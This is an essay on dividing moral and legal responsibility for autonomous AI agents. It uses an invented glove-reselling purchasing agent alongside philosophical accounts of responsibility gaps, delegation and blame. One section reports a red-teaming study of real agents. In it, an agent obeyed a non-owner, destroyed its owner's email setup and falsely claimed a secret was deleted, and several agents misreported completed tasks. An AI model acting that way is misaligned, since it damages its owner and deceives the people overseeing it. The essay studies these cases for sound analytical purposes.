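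One way to test whether an agent responds to reasons is to change the reasons and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose someone tells the agent that the second clinic will have to cancel operations if it pays $14 a box. A trading program that reads only prices cannot take this into account. An agent that runs on a language model may lower its price, apparently for that reason. But if it also lowers its price for any clinic that writes in capital letters, it is probably responding to something other than the threat to operations.

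*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem in terms of competence and performance. A suitable answer is a performance, and it does not prove that the model understands which considerations matter. The paper concludes that current language models lack moral competence if such competence includes motivation and concern for others.

### Causing a harm, answering for it and deserving blame

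Someone can owe an answer for a harm without deserving blame for it, as a dog owner who took every reasonable care might. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener calls people answerable when others can sensibly ask them for the reasons behind their conduct. They have to explain what they were trying to do and why it seemed right, whereas an eyewitness only reports what happened. In his view, people are answerable if they caused a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

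Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would wrong the parents if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that he owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

He supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's principle that when someone fails to satisfy a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. David Shoemaker does not accept the conclusion, because he holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's.

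The glove agent caused the sale, but it is doubtful that the agent can answer for it. Its log might show that it sold the gloves because $14 is more than $8, but that only explains what caused the sale. The agent could also generate an apology and a promise not to do it again. But if the designer replaces the model next week, the new one may sell the gloves again, and nobody can hold the old one to its promise. An answer from the designer would be more useful to the clinic, because the designer can change how the agent measures profit.

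### Matthias's responsibility gap

If the agent is not responsible, it seems that some person must be. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that this does not follow. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among suitable alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or sufficiently control what such a machine does in a particular case.
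3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.

One can conclude that nobody is responsible only if the machine isn't responsible either. In that case, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a growing number of harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias says that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine has no such manual because its behaviour depends on what it encounters after leaving the factory. For example, a lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error may leave an executive waiting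 for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting. Errors like this are part of how the lift learns, so its designer has to permit them.

In another of his examples, a robot pet that can change its way of walking discovers that galloping makes its battery last longer, and it injures a child while galloping through the apartment. Nobody told the pet to gallop or the glove agent to sell. Each found a new behaviour that improved its own measure of performance.

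The second premise needs adjusting for today's agents. A purchasing agent's model often stays the same while the agent works, but the agent's behaviour still depends on web pages and messages that its designer has never seen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to such agents on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But responsibility does not require complete control. An employer can be responsible for some of the harm its staff cause, and a rider for some of the harm a horse causes, without completely controlling them.

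### Replies to the gap argument

The first premise is about control over a particular act, but people can also be responsible for taking a risk. Drivers who speed past a school deserve blame even though they can't know which child they might hit. Suppose a designer knows from testing that one order in 1,000 goes wrong, and its customers place 50,000 orders a month. The designer can't tell which orders will fail, but it can expect about 50 failures a month.

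Matthias anticipated this reply. He grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. He adds that a statistic about errors doesn't settle who is responsible, because it can't guarantee that any particular error won't happen. This dismisses the reply too quickly. People who ask who is to blame for a failed order would usually accept the answer "the firm that expected 50 of these a month and told nobody". If the firm had disclosed the risk and the risk was reasonable, they might also accept that nobody was to blame.

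The reply covers only risks that someone knew of or should have known of, but the number of such risks grows with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it because it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, but today nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse. The designer of the first agent to resell its owner's stock might likewise plead surprise, but that excuse would no longer work once many agents had done the same.

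People can also accept responsibility in advance for acts they will not control. The Technology and Society recommendations quote the computer scientists Mamdani and Pitt, who propose that the owner "assumes responsibility for all possible behavior of an agent" while it acts on the owner's behalf, without having to approve every action. An owner can promise to explain what the agent does and to make good any damage. But this promise does not make the owner guilty of what the agent does, just as parents who promise to pay for whatever their child breaks have not broken anything themselves. The promise is also unfair if the owner had to make it to get any agent at all and had no way to limit what the agent could do.

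Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who wrote those recommendations, deny that the complexity of the technology could itself create a responsibility gap. They argue that a gap would appear only if people decided to trust a learning program without knowing how it would behave, and to do without practices that assign responsibility to those who made the decision.

Matthias would reply that society needs such programs because simpler ones cannot diagnose patients or coordinate sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. That may be true of the lifts, but the argument is less convincing for buying a clinic's gloves. Even if the clinic needs a learning agent to compare suppliers, it does not need to give that agent a seller's login.

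Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology has created a responsibility gap. Both pessimists, who want to scale back or suspend AI systems, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap, make this assumption. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI causes no gap.

Kiener's account of answerability offers one way to defend this position. Many people contribute to what an AI system does, and each of those who had a duty to guard against the harm must answer for it, so there are many responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to be effective, and a clinic that can question six parties may not get a satisfactory answer from any of them.

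If these replies are right, the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias described. When an agent does harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, several people may owe an explanation even though none deserves blame. Matthias accepts that such cases existed before learning machines. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such cases more common, but they do not create a new kind of case.

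Some philosophers in Friedman's survey of the debate, *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, accept that gaps exist but see little need for concern. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that a gap is sometimes welcome. Suppose two clinics urgently need the last box of gloves. Whoever chooses between them may feel guilty either way, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare them that guilt. This argument does not help with version A, because the agent could have kept the gloves without harming anyone.

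### A source of harm or a moral agent

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that a program could be a moral agent without being responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a program as a source of moral action if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive at a suitable level of abstraction (the terms in which an observer describes a system). They call such a program accountable, meaning that people may correct, modify or delete it. They compare it to a dog, which can damage property or save lives, and which people correct without considering it morally responsible.

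At the level of messages, purchases and sales, the glove agent meets all three conditions, but the proxy bidder does not because it never adapts. In version B, the glove agent is therefore a source of the second clinic's $360 loss, whether or not the sale broke any rule. Floridi and Sanders see an advantage in being able to deal with such an agent directly, without always having to find a responsible human.

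Johnson considers this dangerous because it draws attention away from the people who build and use the programs. She agrees that programs belong to the moral world and that their design carries the intentions of their makers and users, but she denies that programs have intentions of their own or can be moral agents. When a person acts through a program, she thinks moral evaluation should cover the designer, the program and the user together. *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability* (Johnson, 2011) also argues that thinking of such systems as autonomous is morally problematic because of what this suggests about responsibility.

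The glove case supports her concern. If the clinic deletes its agent, the designer can still sell the next clinic an agent with the same faulty measure of profit. Floridi and Sanders's view doesn't excuse the designer, since they could agree that someone should correct the designer's product too. But their view makes it easier for the designer to end the inquiry with the agent.

John Sullins set a higher standard for robots. A robot must have significant autonomy from other agents, behave in ways that look intentional at a suitable level of abstraction, and hold a role that carries responsibilities. He would call a robot that did a human nurse's work and understood its duties to others a "full moral agent". The glove agent holds a role with duties, such as paying for what it orders. But a marketplace can assign those duties to any program that follows the message format, so having the role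 is no evidence that the agent understands them.

### Quasi-responsibility and the corporate analogy

Stahl sets aside what goes on inside the computer and argues that people ascribe responsibility to one another to improve social conditions, mainly through sanctions. If ascribing it to a computer serves that purpose, people may do so, but he calls the result quasi-responsibility because the computer does not meet the usual conditions. His example is a large multinational corporation's planning software, which shapes so many decisions and contains so much work by so many people that an outcome can rarely be traced to anyone in particular. A court could impose a sanction on the software by forbidding its use.

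Stahl concedes that such a sanction would eventually affect the people who own, use or sell the software. He still thinks it is useful to start with the software when nobody can tell how to divide responsibility among individuals. A product recall can similarly begin before anyone has found the person at fault.

He also admits that someone would have to define where the quasi-responsible system begins and ends. This is a serious problem for the glove agent. If the marketplace bans the agent's account, the owner can open another. If it bans the underlying model, it shuts out thousands of agents that never resold anything. A ban on agents that measure profit against purchase price would suit version A better, but it amounts to a rule for designers.

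Companies offer another comparison, since many people blame a company without blaming any particular member of it. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defends the view that some organised groups are moral agents in their own right, and that their responsibility is more than the sum of their members' responsibilities. Suppose every department of a wholesaler follows its procedure carefully, but the firm has no procedure for finding expired stock. The firm may deserve blame for selling expired gloves even if none of its employees does.

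List later argued tentatively that AI systems might also qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, whom Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote, made a similar argument about criminal law. He considers it unreasonable for the law to treat an abstract corporation as having life, freedom and property but refuse the same treatment to AI systems, which simulate these human attributes better.

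The comparison fails at an important point, because a company contains people who can understand a complaint, change a procedure and keep a promise made in the company's name, and the glove agent contains no such people. The people around it work for the clinic, the marketplace and the firms that built it. If List's view of groups is right, those organisations can themselves take the blame, which makes it less necessary to blame the agent. Anyone who doubts that companies themselves can be morally responsible has even less reason to accept the analogy.

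List also proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that requiring systems to function as moral agents is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Whether the law should treat an agent as a legal person is a separate, largely financial question.

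### Can a language model commit itself?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible because they cannot commit themselves to anything. People who deliberately deceive someone express a commitment, however bad, and can defend or repudiate it. We do not blame people in the same way for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure, because it expresses no commitment of theirs.

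Keshet thinks commitment requires two things that language models lack. One is the capacity to regard an action as one's own. The other is intrinsic intentionality, which means that a thought is about something for the thinker, not only for an observer who interprets it. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer that reads 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's output is likewise about things only for those who interpret it.

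He also rejects the idea that randomness gives a model free will. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and often picks one at random. If an agent resells gloves in three out of ten identical trials, the variation does not show that it chose freely in those three.

This is right about the random draw, but it doesn't settle whether the calculation before the draw could amount to weighing reasons. A description of a brain as signals between cells would not mention reasons either. Keshet accepts that physical processes may produce intrinsic intentionality, so he needs to explain why this kind of computation cannot.

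Keshet's explanation is that the models learn statistical patterns in text without access to the things the text refers to, and that adding images or sound has so far helped only a little. Purchasing agents weaken this point slightly, because their orders bring real deliveries and they can read that only 60 of 100 boxes arrived. Keshet also says that developers use sampling only after training, but they train some models further by rewarding sampled answers. Neither objection proves that an agent can commit itself.

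Keshet's evidence about consistency is more persuasive. A model may output the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two. A designer could reduce the problem by storing every promise and checking each action against the list, perhaps in the notation that Günay and Yolum use for commitments. The glove agent would then be more reliable, but on Keshet's account the list would still mean something only to others. Better behaviour alone would therefore never satisfy him, which makes his position hard to test.

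*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a division among philosophers over whether AI systems can be moral agents. Some think that an AI system could in principle be one if its functional organisation were complex enough. Sceptics deny that current systems qualify, because these systems lack consciousness or moral understanding, or because they act in accordance with reasons but not for those reasons. The two positions are compatible when the first is about possible systems and the second is about existing ones. In 1997, for example, Daniel Dennett thought that a computer could be responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, but that the computers of the time could not do this.

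### Punishment or repair

Blaming people can deter them and others from doing the same thing. Stahl argues that this cannot work on computers, which calculate well but feel no fear. He is only partly right, because a large enough fine will stop the glove agent from reselling, even without fear, as long as its objective counts fines. But the fine then works as a price, and the designer could get the same result by entering a number in the agent's objective before it had done anything wrong.

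Deterrence also depends on others hearing about the penalty. Bhargava and Velasquez quote Samir Chopra and Laurence White's remark that corporations take the punishment of other corporations very seriously. But other purchasing agents will not react to the glove agent's fine unless someone includes it in their data or instructions.

Floridi and Sanders's remedies, modifying or deleting the agent, could be punishment or repair. Retraining an agent makes sense exactly where repair does. If tests show that an agent that has never sold anything is likely to resell gloves next week, its designer should retrain it now, although punishing it for something it has not done would be unjust. If an agent has already resold gloves and its owner is about to shut it down permanently, retraining it would be pointless, but people who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would still see a reason to punish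 it, if it were the kind of thing that could be punished. A designer may also retrain the model behind 1,000 agents because one of them sold gloves, and nobody would think that the other 999 had been punished unfairly.

Some critics of machine responsibility argue that computers cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. Evidence that an agent could suffer would remove this objection and give its designer a reason to retrain it carefully. It would not show that the agent is responsible, because babies can also suffer and nobody holds them responsible for what they do.

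Blame can also express resentment without any further purpose. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the dispute over these gaps to an older one about how much reactions like resentment matter. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, people's anger at software agents deserves some attention. But people also get angry at printers, so anger alone can't show that an agent is a fitting target.

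The clinic's manager might feel better after reprimanding the glove agent, and if the agent runs on a language model, the reprimand may change its behavior for the rest of the session. A calm instruction not to sell the clinic's gloves would probably work as well, if the agent still has that instruction the next day.

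## Dividing moral responsibility among owner, designer and platform

Reprimanding the glove agent does not help anyone who lost out from its sale. They can complain to the clinic that sent it, the firms that built it or the marketplace where it traded, but each has a defence. The clinic never asked for a sale, the firms did not know that the second clinic existed, and the marketplace had not seen the order for 100 boxes.

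### The owner chose to delegate

The clinic decided to let a program shop for it, chose this program and gave it money. In version B, the clinic also ends up with the $360 that the second clinic overpaid. If it kept this money, few people would accept its claim that it had nothing to do with the sale.

Mamdani and Pitt (2000), in *Responsible agent behavior*, also hold the owner responsible, but for a different reason. An intelligent agent may have too many internal states for anyone to test them all, so even after a year of good behaviour, its owner can conclude only that it has not broken a rule yet. Mamdani and Pitt therefore want an identifiable human to answer for everything it does. This is convenient for outsiders such as the second clinic, which can complain to one named owner without first working out whether the model, the agent's instructions or the marketplace's rules produced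 the sale.

Mamdani and Pitt compared the owner to a motorist, who registers a car, passes a test, buys insurance and pays tax to use roads that belong to someone else. Yip and Cunningham, in *Some Issues on Agent Ownership*, pointed out that the comparison is flawed because the buyer of one agent can run many copies of it at once, which a motorist cannot do with a car. A motorist also watches the road and steers, whereas the clinic delegated its purchases so that it would not have to watch. The clinic is more like someone who hires a driver, and who is responsible for the choice of driver more than for each decision the driver makes.

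The owner is least to blame when it could neither understand nor limit the agent. In version A, the fault is in a measure of profit that the clinic probably never saw, and the clinic bears the loss. The clinic would deserve some blame if the agent had come with a buyer-only setting and someone at the clinic had switched it off. If the agent had no such setting, the clinic's only mistake may have been to trust the product.

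### The designer set the objective

The designer decided that the agent would compare the sale price with the $8 it had paid. A test in a market with rising prices would probably have exposed the error before any clinic used the agent. A designer also hears from all its customers. If three clinics out of 2,000 report missing stock, each may think its case is an isolated accident, but the designer can see a pattern and protect every clinic with one correction.

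In version B the agent measured its owner's gain correctly, so the designer can say that it served the customer, as a purchasing agent should. But a designer who gives an agent the means to sell, and an objective that rewards selling, can foresee that it will sell to people who lose by it. Designers could at least leave selling off until the owner switches it on. Technology and Society supports this view by recommending that agents be developed so that humans can be responsible for them.

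The designer's best defence is that it does not know what task the agent will be given. The developer of the model may not know that anyone will connect it to a glove marketplace, and the builder of the agent may not know how the model's training affects the agent's choices. Yip and Cunningham add that copies of one agent come to behave differently because each takes in different information from its surroundings. A designer may therefore have tested a copy that never sold anything. These differences may reasonably excuse the designer for a surprising decision by one copy, but not for a power to sell that every copy had from the start.

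### The platform sees both sides of the trade

The marketplace's records show that the glove agent bought at $8 and offered the same product at $14. Neither clinic knew both facts. The marketplace also wrote the rule that let the quickest agent take all 160 boxes. If it charges a fee on every sale, it earned two fees on each resold box.

The platform cannot see what the owners wanted, so in version A its records look like those of any small reseller. It may not even know who the owner is. Yip and Cunningham found in 2002 that a leading standard for agent platforms had an optional field for the owner's name but no way to verify it, so anyone could enter someone else's name. A marketplace today has less excuse for this ignorance, since it can refuse agents that lack a verifiable mandate.

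Blaming platforms for every trade they might have stopped would also give the marketplace a reason to block any resale that looked odd, including the one by the clinic with burst pipes.

### Responsibility as the power to prevent harm

The arguments so far appeal to gains, choices, knowledge and rules. Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, reduce these to a single criterion, the power to prevent harm. On their account, a party that had this power is socially responsible for the harm, whether or not it caused or intended it. The power includes both the practical means to act and the mental capacity to foresee the consequences. Bystanders who watch an assault and could have intervened are responsible for it in this sense. A small child who breaks something may not be, although her parents may be.

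Guilt applies only to those who are responsible for a harm and also caused it. The marketplace could therefore be responsible for the second clinic's loss without being guilty of it. It would still have to explain why the loss happened and perhaps help to repair it.

Conte and Paolucci also hold that people cannot give up this responsibility at will, only the privileges that bring it. A marketplace that stops reading its sales records to avoid noticing resales remains responsible as long as it could have read them. This seems right, because otherwise parties could reduce their responsibility by learning less.

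Accepting a task creates a different kind of responsibility. If Mary agrees to send a fax for her colleague John, she has to check that it went through, but she does not have to call the recipient to ask whether it is legible unless she agreed to that too. Likewise, a marketplace that promises only to match orders has accepted less responsibility than one that advertises "fair prices for clinics". The task does not replace Mary's basic responsibility, so she is still to blame if she breaks the fax machine.

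Conte and Paolucci distinguish shared from collective responsibility. Responsibility is shared when each party could have acted without the others, as bystanders could, and collective when the parties have taken on a task together. Suppose Mary and Ron both tell John that they will get his fax sent, without deciding which of them will send it. If the fax is never sent, John can hold the pair responsible, and they have to decide between themselves who makes it up to him.

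The clinic, the designer and the marketplace never took on a joint task, so their responsibility in version B is shared. But if a model developer and an agent builder sell one product together, their responsibility could be collective. That would help a customer who can't tell whose part failed. The drawback, as Conte and Paolucci point out, is that outsiders then cannot see who did what.

Conte and Paolucci's treatment of shared responsibility is less convincing. They say that each party is accountable only for a share of the harm, which shrinks as more parties share it, and they connect this with the finding that people help less often when there are more bystanders. But if the marketplace could have stopped the resale by itself, the designer's power to stop it too would not have made that any harder. The account is also very broad, since a payment company that could have refused the transaction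 might also count as responsible. Narrowing it requires knowing how much each party's power mattered, and they leave measuring such degrees mostly to later work.

### What delegation passes on

An owner might reply that it handed the task over, and the responsibility with it. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, give a formal reason to reject this. They write T<sub>x</sub>α for "x is responsible for action α being done" and S<sub>x</sub>A for "x is responsible for bringing about the state of affairs A". If x makes y responsible for doing α, two things follow:

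S<sub>x</sub>T<sub>y</sub>α → T<sub>y</sub>α

S<sub>x</sub>T<sub>y</sub>α → T<sub>x</sub>α

In this logic, delegating a task makes the delegate responsible for it without releasing the delegator. A manager who has to submit a report and orders a subordinate to do it is still responsible for the report. If the subordinate passes the job to someone else, all three are responsible.

An instruction has this effect only in a suitable setting, for instance when it comes from someone with authority over the delegate. The delegate must also fulfil it "wholeheartedly", which means having a plan for carrying it out and acting on that plan at every stage. If the report arrives only because somebody else happened to send it, the subordinate has not met this condition. The delegator can also add a guard, such as "do this, and do not make anyone else responsible for it". A clinic that does not want its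 purchasing agent to hire other agents would need such a guard.

The clinic delegated buying, so these rules make it responsible for the purchase of 100 boxes, but they don't directly cover the sale. Norman and Reed give another example that is closer to the sale, in which a consultant releases a psychiatric patient, who goes home and murders his family. They accept that the consultant is responsible for making the killing possible, but they do not accept, as a general rule, that the consultant may become responsible for the killing itself. Whether the consultant deserves any blame for making it possible depends on things like what the consultant knew. By the same reasoning, a clinic that gives its agent a seller's login is responsible for making a sale possible, and how much blame it deserves depends on whether it had any reason to expect one.

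Norman and Reed also distinguish between not doing something oneself and ensuring that nobody does it. In their view, a girl who decides not to stop other children throwing mud pies is not responsible for the throwing. Conte and Paolucci would hold her responsible for any harm that she could have foreseen and prevented. If the marketplace in version B had no rule against resale and simply let the sale happen, its responsibility depends heavily on which view is right. But Norman and Reed assume that the girl did not encourage the throwing in some other way, and a marketplace that earns a fee on each resale may have encouraged the sale.

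The logic is limited here because it treats people and programs alike. If the glove agent cannot be morally responsible, no one bears the delegate's part of the moral responsibility, and only the owner's part remains. The logic is more informative when the delegate is a firm, such as one that runs the agent for the clinic.

### Harm from harmless steps

Sometimes a bad outcome occurs although no individual did anything wrong. Suppose fifty clinics each tell their agents to keep four spare boxes of gloves as a sensible precaution. The agents buy 200 extra boxes on the same morning, and a clinic that logs on at noon finds none left. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, calls such an outcome a distributed moral action because morally neutral steps led to something bad.

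He argues that ethics overlooks these cases when it looks only at intentions. If one clinic intends its purchase and so does another, it does not follow that they intend the shortage. Floridi therefore starts from the harm and works back through the network of people and programs that produced it:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network that caused it.
3. Treat every party in the network, by default, as fully and equally responsible.
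4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

By default, all the clinics, the marketplace and the designers of the agents would be responsible. A party could escape this responsibility by showing that it was not involved, as a clinic that bought no spare boxes could. Floridi also counts programs among the responsible parties, on much the same conditions that he and Sanders had set for moral agents.

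One objection is that this blames the innocent, such as a clinic that bought four boxes and could not have known about the other 49. Floridi concedes that the result is sometimes tragic and unfair. In other cases, he says, the parties know beforehand that all of them will be responsible, and the purpose is to make them prevent the harm, not to punish them. For example, if the marketplace announced that it would hold every buyer to account for a shortage caused by spare orders, the clinics would have a reason to ask for a common limit.

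Floridi illustrates this with two rulings of the Dutch Supreme Court. In 1931 the court considered four boats moored abreast where only three were allowed, and held only the fourth responsible. In 1948 it considered three cyclists riding side by side when the law allowed at most two, and held all three fully responsible, including the two who were there first. A cyclist can easily drop back, but it was much harder for the boats already moored to correct the violation.

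These rulings fit the view that responsibility depends on the power to prevent harm better than the view that everyone involved is responsible. All four boats contributed to the breach, but the court excused three of them. Floridi allows for this by letting circumstances override the default, and suggests that responsibility could be proportional to the ability to avoid the harm. With that change, his proposal seems fair to parties who can act on the announcement, but it remains unfair to a small clinic that cannot influence the marketplace's rules or buy gloves elsewhere.

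He also worries that full responsibility could make people too cautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, and some clinics might keep no spare gloves, which would be dangerous in an epidemic. He suggests incentives to take reasonable risks and social pressure on people who are reckless.

### Scores that do not add up to one

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern offered a way of measuring how much a party's own choice mattered:

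degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's choice alone decides the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one more could change the result, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

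The same method applies to the glove case. Suppose the owner did not limit the agent to buying, the designer did not make it ask before selling, and the marketplace did not compare sales with purchases. If any one of these safeguards would have stopped the resale, each party's choice was decisive on its own, and each scores 1. If stopping the resale took two safeguards, one other party would have had to add its safeguard before a given party's choice could make the difference, so each scores 1/2.

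The scores add up to 3 when one safeguard was enough and to 1.5 when two were needed, so they are not shares of a total and cannot be used to divide a bill. This makes sense for blame, since three people who could each have stopped a harm alone are not each one-third as blameworthy just because there were three of them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a bill into shares that add up to the total. Suppose the resale forced the second clinic to cancel appointments, which cost it $600 that nobody else gained. To divide that bill, one takes the owner, designer and platform in every possible order and adds their safeguards one at a time. In each order, the party whose safeguard first makes the protection sufficient is charged the whole $600. Each party's share is the average of its charges over all six orders.

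| What would have stopped the resale | Scores (owner, designer, platform) | Sum of scores | Shapley split of $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one safeguard | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | $200, $200, $200 |
| Any two | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | $200, $200, $200 |
| All three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | $200, $200, $200 |
| The owner's alone, or the other two together | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | $400, $100, $100 |

In the first three rows, the parties are in the same position, so they split the bill equally no matter how easy the harm was to prevent. The scores, however, do show how easy it was. Rescaling the scores does not always give the split either. In the last row, the owner would pay $300 instead of $400.

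The scores wrongly allow a firm to halve its responsibility by splitting in two, which matters for agents built by two firms. Suppose that any one safeguard is enough, but the designer's safeguard now requires action from both the model's developer and the agent's builder. Each can act decisively only if the other acts too, so each scores 1/2, where a single designer would have scored 1.

The scores also don't account for what the parties knew. Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging a party's score over the situations it considered possible. If the marketplace believed that nine owners in ten limit their agents to buying, and any one safeguard is enough, its blame is 1/10, because in the other nine cases the owner's limit would have prevented the harm anyway. But if the marketplace had never checked what owners do, it would be fairer to calculate its blame from what it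 would have believed after checking.

### An agent that damaged its owner's email

The glove case is simple because it is invented. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using six real agents and trying to break them. Four of the agents ran on the language model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, email and a place on a chat server, where its owner and other people could give it requests. The study describes eleven cases of failure to show that such failures can happen, but it does not estimate how often they do.

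In one case, a researcher entrusted a secret to an agent that belonged to someone else, then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent disabled its owner's email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. The study's discussion describes the loss of the entire mail server, but according to the case report, the agent lost only its local setup. The email was still in the mailbox at the provider, although the agent had claimed that the secret was gone.

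Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates without choosing among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software framework around the model, and the model's provider. They conclude that responsibility in such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and they ask builders and deployers at least to state what human oversight exists and what it can achieve. They include the agent only to raise the question of its fault, since they use "responsibility" to refer to the responsibility of people and institutions.

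The list includes the person who made the request, whom a division among owner, designer and platform leaves out. If a real stranger had done this to harm the owner, most people would blame the stranger first. Mamdani and Pitt's principle helps little here because the owner was the main victim, and owners gain nothing by answering to themselves. The principle would matter to the people corresponding with the agent by email, because the damage affected them too.

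Under Norman and Reed's logic, the requester did not properly delegate the task, because the requester had no authority over the agent. But the logic also holds that anyone responsible for another's doing something is responsible for its being done, and this includes the requester. On Conte and Paolucci's account, the owner and the two kinds of designer are also responsible if they could have foreseen and prevented the damage. If each of the four could have prevented it alone, each scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. None of them can then use the others' failures as an excuse, but the scores don't determine who should reinstall the email.

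Responsibility may be easier to attribute in this case than Shapira and colleagues suggest. They blame the framework's developers for giving the agent unrestricted access to its machine, but they also describe this access as one of the choices made for the project, which suggests that the people who deployed the agent were responsible. The choice was reasonable for an experiment meant to find weaknesses, but anyone who made it in a clinic would deserve serious blame.

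The case against designers rests on a more general finding, that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive. An owner can restrict what such an agent can do, but cannot correct this tendency by naming the owner in its instructions, because other people can imitate the owner. Designers who have read the study can no longer claim that they did not expect this problem.

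### Agents that can give an account

Dividing responsibility requires facts about who instructed the agent, what it was able to do and which checks it passed. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want agents in open systems to supply such facts themselves and to demand them from one another. They found no settled meaning of "accountability", and one review they cite counted 113 conceptions in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. But most conceptions include a relationship between a party that gives an account and a party that may ask for one, and a three-phase process.

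In the glove case, the second clinic's agent might ask the seller's agent why the gloves cost $14. In the information phase, the seller's agent discloses that it bought them for $8 that morning. In the debating phase, the clinic's agent asks the seller's agent whether its owner had ordered a sale, and the seller's agent can justify itself or point to mitigating circumstances. In the judgment phase, the clinic's agent decides how to respond. It might demand a refund, report the seller to the marketplace or ask for a change to prevent a repeat.

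An agent that may have to explain its actions must decide which information to keep before it knows who will ask for it, and the marketplace must decide who has a right to ask. A competitor should not be able to obtain a clinic's purchase history by asking the clinic's agent to explain itself. Cranefield and Oren expect such explanations to be useful for more than assigning blame, since one agent could learn from another's explanation which rules apply and which plans work.

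People who know that they may have to justify themselves often become too cautious. Cranefield and Oren think that rational agents designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem. This is optimistic, because an agent whose objective counts penalties may also avoid useful trades that it expects to have trouble explaining. For example, the clinic with burst pipes might find that its agent refuses to sell.

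An agent's account can also be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported completing tasks when the system's state showed otherwise. An agent that sold gloves against its owner's wishes might similarly report that the owner had approved. The second clinic would need to compare the account with the signed mandate and the marketplace's records, so the owner and the platform have to keep evidence that the agent cannot alter.

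## Legal responsibility for the contracts an agent makes

The marketplace's records can prove that the glove agent offered 60 boxes and that the second clinic accepted, but whether the first clinic has sold anything depends on attribution, the legal step of treating an agent's act as the act of a particular person or firm. If the law attributes the sale to the first clinic, that clinic owes the second clinic 60 boxes, even if nobody at the first clinic is to blame.

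Lawyers think about a software agent's contracts in two ways. In one, the agent is a tool, like a vending machine, and everything it does counts as its owner's act. In the other, the agent is something like an employee with limited authority. For example, a café is bound if its waiter sells a customer a sandwich too cheaply, but not if the waiter sells the customer the café's delivery van. The tool view has no such limit, so an owner who wants to escape a bad contract the agent made needs some other ground, such as mistake.

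### Rules that treat the agent as a tool

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for US states. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. Section 14 contains three rules on automated transactions. The first allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the wording on the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* page. The second allows a program and a person to form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the seller's program will then complete the sale. Under the third, which Counsel Stack reproduces from Alabama's code, the law that would otherwise apply determines the terms of the contract.

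Section 14 removes the objection that no human looked at a contract, but leaves other objections in place. The statute calls such programs "electronic agents", but its official comments compare them to tools, whose users are generally responsible for the results.

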